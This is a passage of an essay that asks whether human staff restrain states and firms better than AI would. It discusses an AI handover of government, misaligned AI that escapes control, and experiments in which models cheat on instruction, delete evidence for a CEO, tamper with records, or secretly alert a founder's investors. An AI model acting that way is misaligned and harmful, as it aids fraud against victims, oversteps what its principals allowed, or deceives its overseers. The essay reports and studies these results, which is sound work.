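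The case is easiest to see if we think of the state as a provider of services. People want it to keep them safe, pay their pensions and settle their disputes fairly. If machines could do these things better, insisting on human officials would mean putting up with more crime and worse hospitals. A patient who gets an operation a year sooner is unlikely to mind that a machine arranged it instead of a civil servant.

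Runciman's own premises strengthen this case. He told Lewis that people are "very lucky" to live in a world organised by states and corporations, which are efficient because they are impersonal. He also said that the modern state had created the worst wars in history and was capable of genocide. Human officials helped carry out both. If the state has been a machine since Hobbes, Alexander can reasonably ask why its human parts should not be replaced with better ones.

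Runciman can reply that a household can switch energy companies, but nobody can easily switch away from a state that controls the army and the currency. Even if machines served people better at first, people would need some way to judge whether the machines still did so twenty years later, and the power to take back control if they didn't. At present people have some power because the state needs their work, taxes and obedience. After a complete handover, they would depend on the AI continuing to serve them well.

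Alexander's position assumes that the AI is aligned, so its goodwill might last. But this requires much more from alignment than preventing a takeover does. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* rejects a standard its author once held, that success means building AI systems to which people would happily give almost any amount of power. AI that falls well short of that standard could still be safe enough to use under supervision, but handing over the state would require AI that comes close to meeting it.

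Another of Runciman's replies is that governing involves binding decisions as well as services, and being good at answers does not entitle a machine to make those decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who also favours a handover, challenges this by proposing AIs that reflect on moral philosophy and change their values when they encounter better arguments. If moral questions have correct answers, such an AI might find them, and Runciman's distinction between answers and decisions would be harder to maintain. People would then have to live under conclusions they had not reached and might not accept.

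In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) sees that loss of self-determination as the main objection even to the optimistic versions. Alexander could answer that choosing a handover is itself an act of self-determination. But it may be the last such act, and later generations would have no part in it. Duvenaud replied to Wiblin that people should keep control so they can decide what future they want, including one that gives AI a larger role.

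None of this supplies an alternative to a handover. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is unpopular and a bad solution, but have nothing better to offer. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. Runciman's call for institutional design is open to the same complaint, because it names a task and leaves most of the details to others.

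Mowshowitz also quotes two remarks that closely fit Runciman's picture of corporations. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that organisations end up bringing the machine future about faster, whatever their original goal. Teslo said some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. These are only social media remarks, but in them people who build AI describe companies that carry on regardless of what the people inside them would prefer.

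### If the AI is misaligned

Bensinger and colleagues would object to Runciman from the opposite direction to Alexander. They would argue that an AI much more capable than people and with the wrong goals is dangerous whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a charity runs it. A well-designed ministry would not protect against a system that can deceive everyone who works there. This distinguishes AI from the other three risks on Runciman's list. Unlike a nuclear warhead, which has no aims of its own and stays where a government puts it, a misaligned AI might escape human control.

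Runciman was therefore wrong to tell Lewis that a catastrophe with killer robots would not come from losing control of them. People could lose control of the robots and the institutions together, or of the robots alone. A better version of his claim is that institutions decide whether anyone builds such an AI, how quickly, and after what tests. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can delay it only if the company listens, and it may not if a competitor is about to release its own model.

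His critics partly agree. Bensinger and colleagues think catastrophe is avoidable through "a sufficiently aggressive policy response", which only governments could carry out. But once a company has decided to build an AI, good institutions cannot replace the technical work. Even the best-run company could give its researchers all the time they asked for and still build a misaligned AI, if none of them knew how to align it.

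Duvenaud told Wiblin that in the most likely future, gradual disempowerment is partly under way before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. He considers ordinary research on loss of control massively underfunded, and research on keeping a whole civilisation aligned even more so. If he is right about the order of events, institutions also matter to the technical problem, because a misaligned AI has far fewer chances to fail if the government has already put it in charge of the tax office, the power grid and the army than if it has to break into them.

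## Do the people inside really hold states and corporations in check?

Runciman's fear depends on the factual claim that the people inside states and corporations restrain them, and that AI in the same jobs would restrain them less. People might restrain them in at least three ways, and his remarks support some of these better than others.

An official can refuse an order, and Runciman relies on this when he says that a robot in charge of launching weapons won't have qualms. But he was talking about nuclear war, so extending the point to a tax office or an insurer is a reconstruction of his argument rather than something he said.

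Officials also have a reason to think twice because they may lose their jobs over a decision they sign or have to explain it in court. Eagleton reports that Runciman lists worse accountability among the drawbacks of giving AI political power, so he clearly cares about accountability. But the term also covers elections and parliaments, and the point about an individual official's fear of blame is again a reconstruction.

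Finally, an institution that needs people to do its work can't go far beyond what those people will put up with. Kirkus Reviews (2023) quotes Runciman as saying that human beings are the source of the state's "ability to function". That shows the state needs people, but not that this need restrains it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it does in their work on gradual disempowerment.

### Atrocities with people in every post

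The states and companies that carried out colonial killing, genocide and the world wars employed people at every level. The East India Company, which came up in the Lewis and Runciman conversation, had its own army, and its soldiers and clerks were all people. Runciman concedes that the modern state is capable of genocide.

Eagleton makes the historical objection most forcefully. Runciman writes that "we" handed control to the state to be safer, healthier and happier. Eagleton asks whether this "we" includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, or the Native Americans whom European settlers massacred. He calls the process "a smash-and-grab". He is criticizing Runciman's admiration for liberal states, but his examples also weaken the premise that the people inside states hold them in check.

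Few people refused even when refusing carried little risk. Before ordering his men to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish town of Józefów in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse the older ones who didn't feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at once. Others dropped out later in the day, but the killing continued.

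Responsibility often encouraged officials to take part in killing, because they answered to superiors who wanted it done and they could tell themselves that those superiors would carry the blame. Being needed protects only people whose work an institution wants and who are free to withhold it. Settlers who wanted land did not need the people living on it. Where colonial states did want labour, as Eagleton points out, they got it cheaply by coercion.

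Still, a check that often fails can be worth having if perfectly obedient staff would have done more harm, and there is some evidence that they would have. Nazi leaders moved from shooting to gas partly because shooting put such a strain on the men who did it, so even these killers' distress had been an obstacle. But the same example shows a government changing its methods to get around its own staff, long before anyone could replace them with software.

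An imperfect check is also worth more when a single success prevents a catastrophe. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, correctly decided that a computer report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Even if nine officers out of ten would have passed the warning on as genuine, it was still worth having an officer there to judge it.

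The premise also assumes that AI would be a weaker check than people, which can't be determined from history. An AI that refused more often than those policemen did would be an improvement. Testing the assumption would require giving people and AIs the same bad order and comparing how often they refuse.

### Who agrees to cheat?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) did this with a simple game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. A player sees ten rolls of a die and reports them, earning 1 cent for each reported 1, 2 cents for each 2, and so on up to 6 cents, so the player can earn more by lying. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for someone else to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people, and the AI model GPT-4, then carried out the instructions. The human agents did not know whether the writer had a person or a machine in mind.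 They could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

The team repeated the experiment with a tax game. Players earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross.

People and machines nearly always followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents fully complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases across the two games. The AI agents, which by then included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, complied in about 60 per cent of cases in the tax game and about 95 per cent in the die game.

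The researchers then tried to stop the models from cheating with three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting it. They put each message either in the system prompt, where a company gives a model its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. In the die game, GPT-4 was mostly honest under all six combinations. The other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's request. Rahwan admits in *Tempted to cheat*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, that this remedy is impractical, because a user who wants to cheat won't add a sentence forbidding it. More of the messages worked in the tax game, perhaps because the models recognised tax evasion as wrong.

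In separate experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people either reported their own die rolls or told simple software how to report them. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported for themselves, about 75 per cent when they had to specify which number the software should report for each roll, and about 15 per cent when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Most people, it seems, will cheat for money if they don't have to specify how. A minister who gives an automated system a savings target is in much the same position as the person setting the dial.

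But when people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people in the die game, and only slightly more often in the tax game. Vague targets seem to cause most of the cheating, and managers have always been able to give those to human staff.

The compliance rates support Runciman's premise, but the human agents were strangers working online for small payments, with no boss, career or colleagues to worry about. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, an experimenter in the room told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65 per cent gave the maximum shock. A ministry is more like Milgram's laboratory than an online game, so Köbis and colleagues probably overestimate how often officials would refuse.

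AI models have also obeyed in an experiment like Milgram's. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 models with 12 shock buttons, and most reached or approached the last one. The set-up differs too much from Milgram's to compare the rates directly. Unlike Milgram's subjects, the models had to reply in a fixed format, and they often broke it when they refused. The surrounding software then discarded the reply as invalid and asked again, and the model sometimes complied. A company that ran its AI this way might never learn that the AI had refused.

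### Obedience for sale

The models that Köbis and colleagues tested are now old. Later experiments used different tasks, so they can't show whether the same gap between people and machines remains, but they show how much models differ from one another.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, told 16 models that they monitored staff messages for a cryptocurrency firm and had to obey its chief executive. In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and messages a colleague that he is trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive then asks the AI to delete everything the employee wrote that day. In ten runs per model in January 2026, seven models deleted messages every time and four never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all ten times, though it had gone along with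 almost all the cheating in the die game. A model's willingness to lie about pennies is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when someone may be dying.

In a more recent test, a founder is closing his start-up and wants to hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the AI agent on his laptop tampered with the company's records for him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The figures don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers went looking for failures and developed much of the scenario against two particular models. But they leave little doubt that a model can refuse an order like this almost every time.

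AI therefore need not be a weaker check than people. If developers can make refusal reliable, Scott Alexander's case for automating government looks better. But an institution chooses which model to buy, and a ministry that wants obedience could pick an obedient one. People made a similar choice in a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, which let them pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

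It would also lose the variety of its staff. If 100 clerks have to process an unlawful order and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent. The true figure would be lower because real clerks influence one another. But a hundred copies of one model all have the same training, and if it didn't teach them to object to such an order, none of them is likely to refuse.

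A single human objector can also go to a newspaper. Developers mostly don't want AI to do the equivalent. In some of the runs that Lynch and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 discovered the founder's fraud and warned his lawyer and investors without telling him. They treat this as a failure. Under OpenAI's published rules, too, the model should refuse to help but should not take it upon itself to enforce the law. The rule is sensible, since a model that had misread the files could ruin an innocent person. But it also means an AI that behaves exactly as its developer intends will restrain a crooked employer less than a human whistleblower would.

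### Robodebt

An agent who refuses to cheat in the die game prevents the cheating, but a refusal inside a large organisation may change nothing. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen in such an organisation, although it used simple automation rather than AI, and its central step was a division sum.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a total for the year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claims benefits. Her total for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had underreported her income by A$1,000 every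 fortnight she was on benefits, and she would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

Officials used to look into such mismatches themselves, often by asking the employer for records, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department expected the automated system to handle about 783,000 in a single year. The shortage of staff had limited how many people the department could wrongly accuse, though nobody had intended it as a safeguard.

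The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people before it stopped using the method in November 2019. In 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission into the scheme, and her 2023 report called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Her findings give reason to doubt that human officials will stop this kind of thing. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Holmes found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that her minister wanted to pursue it. Campbell had told the commission that the omission was an oversight. In 2018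 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

Some people did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to Campbell in 2017 to warn that the system was producing false debts. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times that year that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change its method. The tribunal did not publish his rulings, so few outsiders knew about them. The scheme collapsed only after Deanna Amato, whom the government had pursued for a debt, took it to the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service.

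In June 2026 a court approved the largest class action settlement in Australian history, and the robodebt scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation. Parliament passed a law in September to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records. Taxpayers, including those who received false debts, will cover the bill, so it does little to deter the next official who is tempted to stay silent.

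Robodebt counts against Runciman's premise because people designed, approved and defended the scheme, and several who could have stopped it had good reason to think it was unlawful. It is weak evidence about modern AI, which could have read the payslips and might have flagged the sum as nonsensical.

The increase in scale supports the premise, and so does Taylor's experience. An agent in the die game could prevent a lie because nobody else would file the report, but Taylor could not prevent a false debt by refusing to work on it, because the computer would send the letter anyway. Officials can restrain an institution by refusing to act only while it needs them to, so automation can weaken the officials who keep their jobs as well as replace others.
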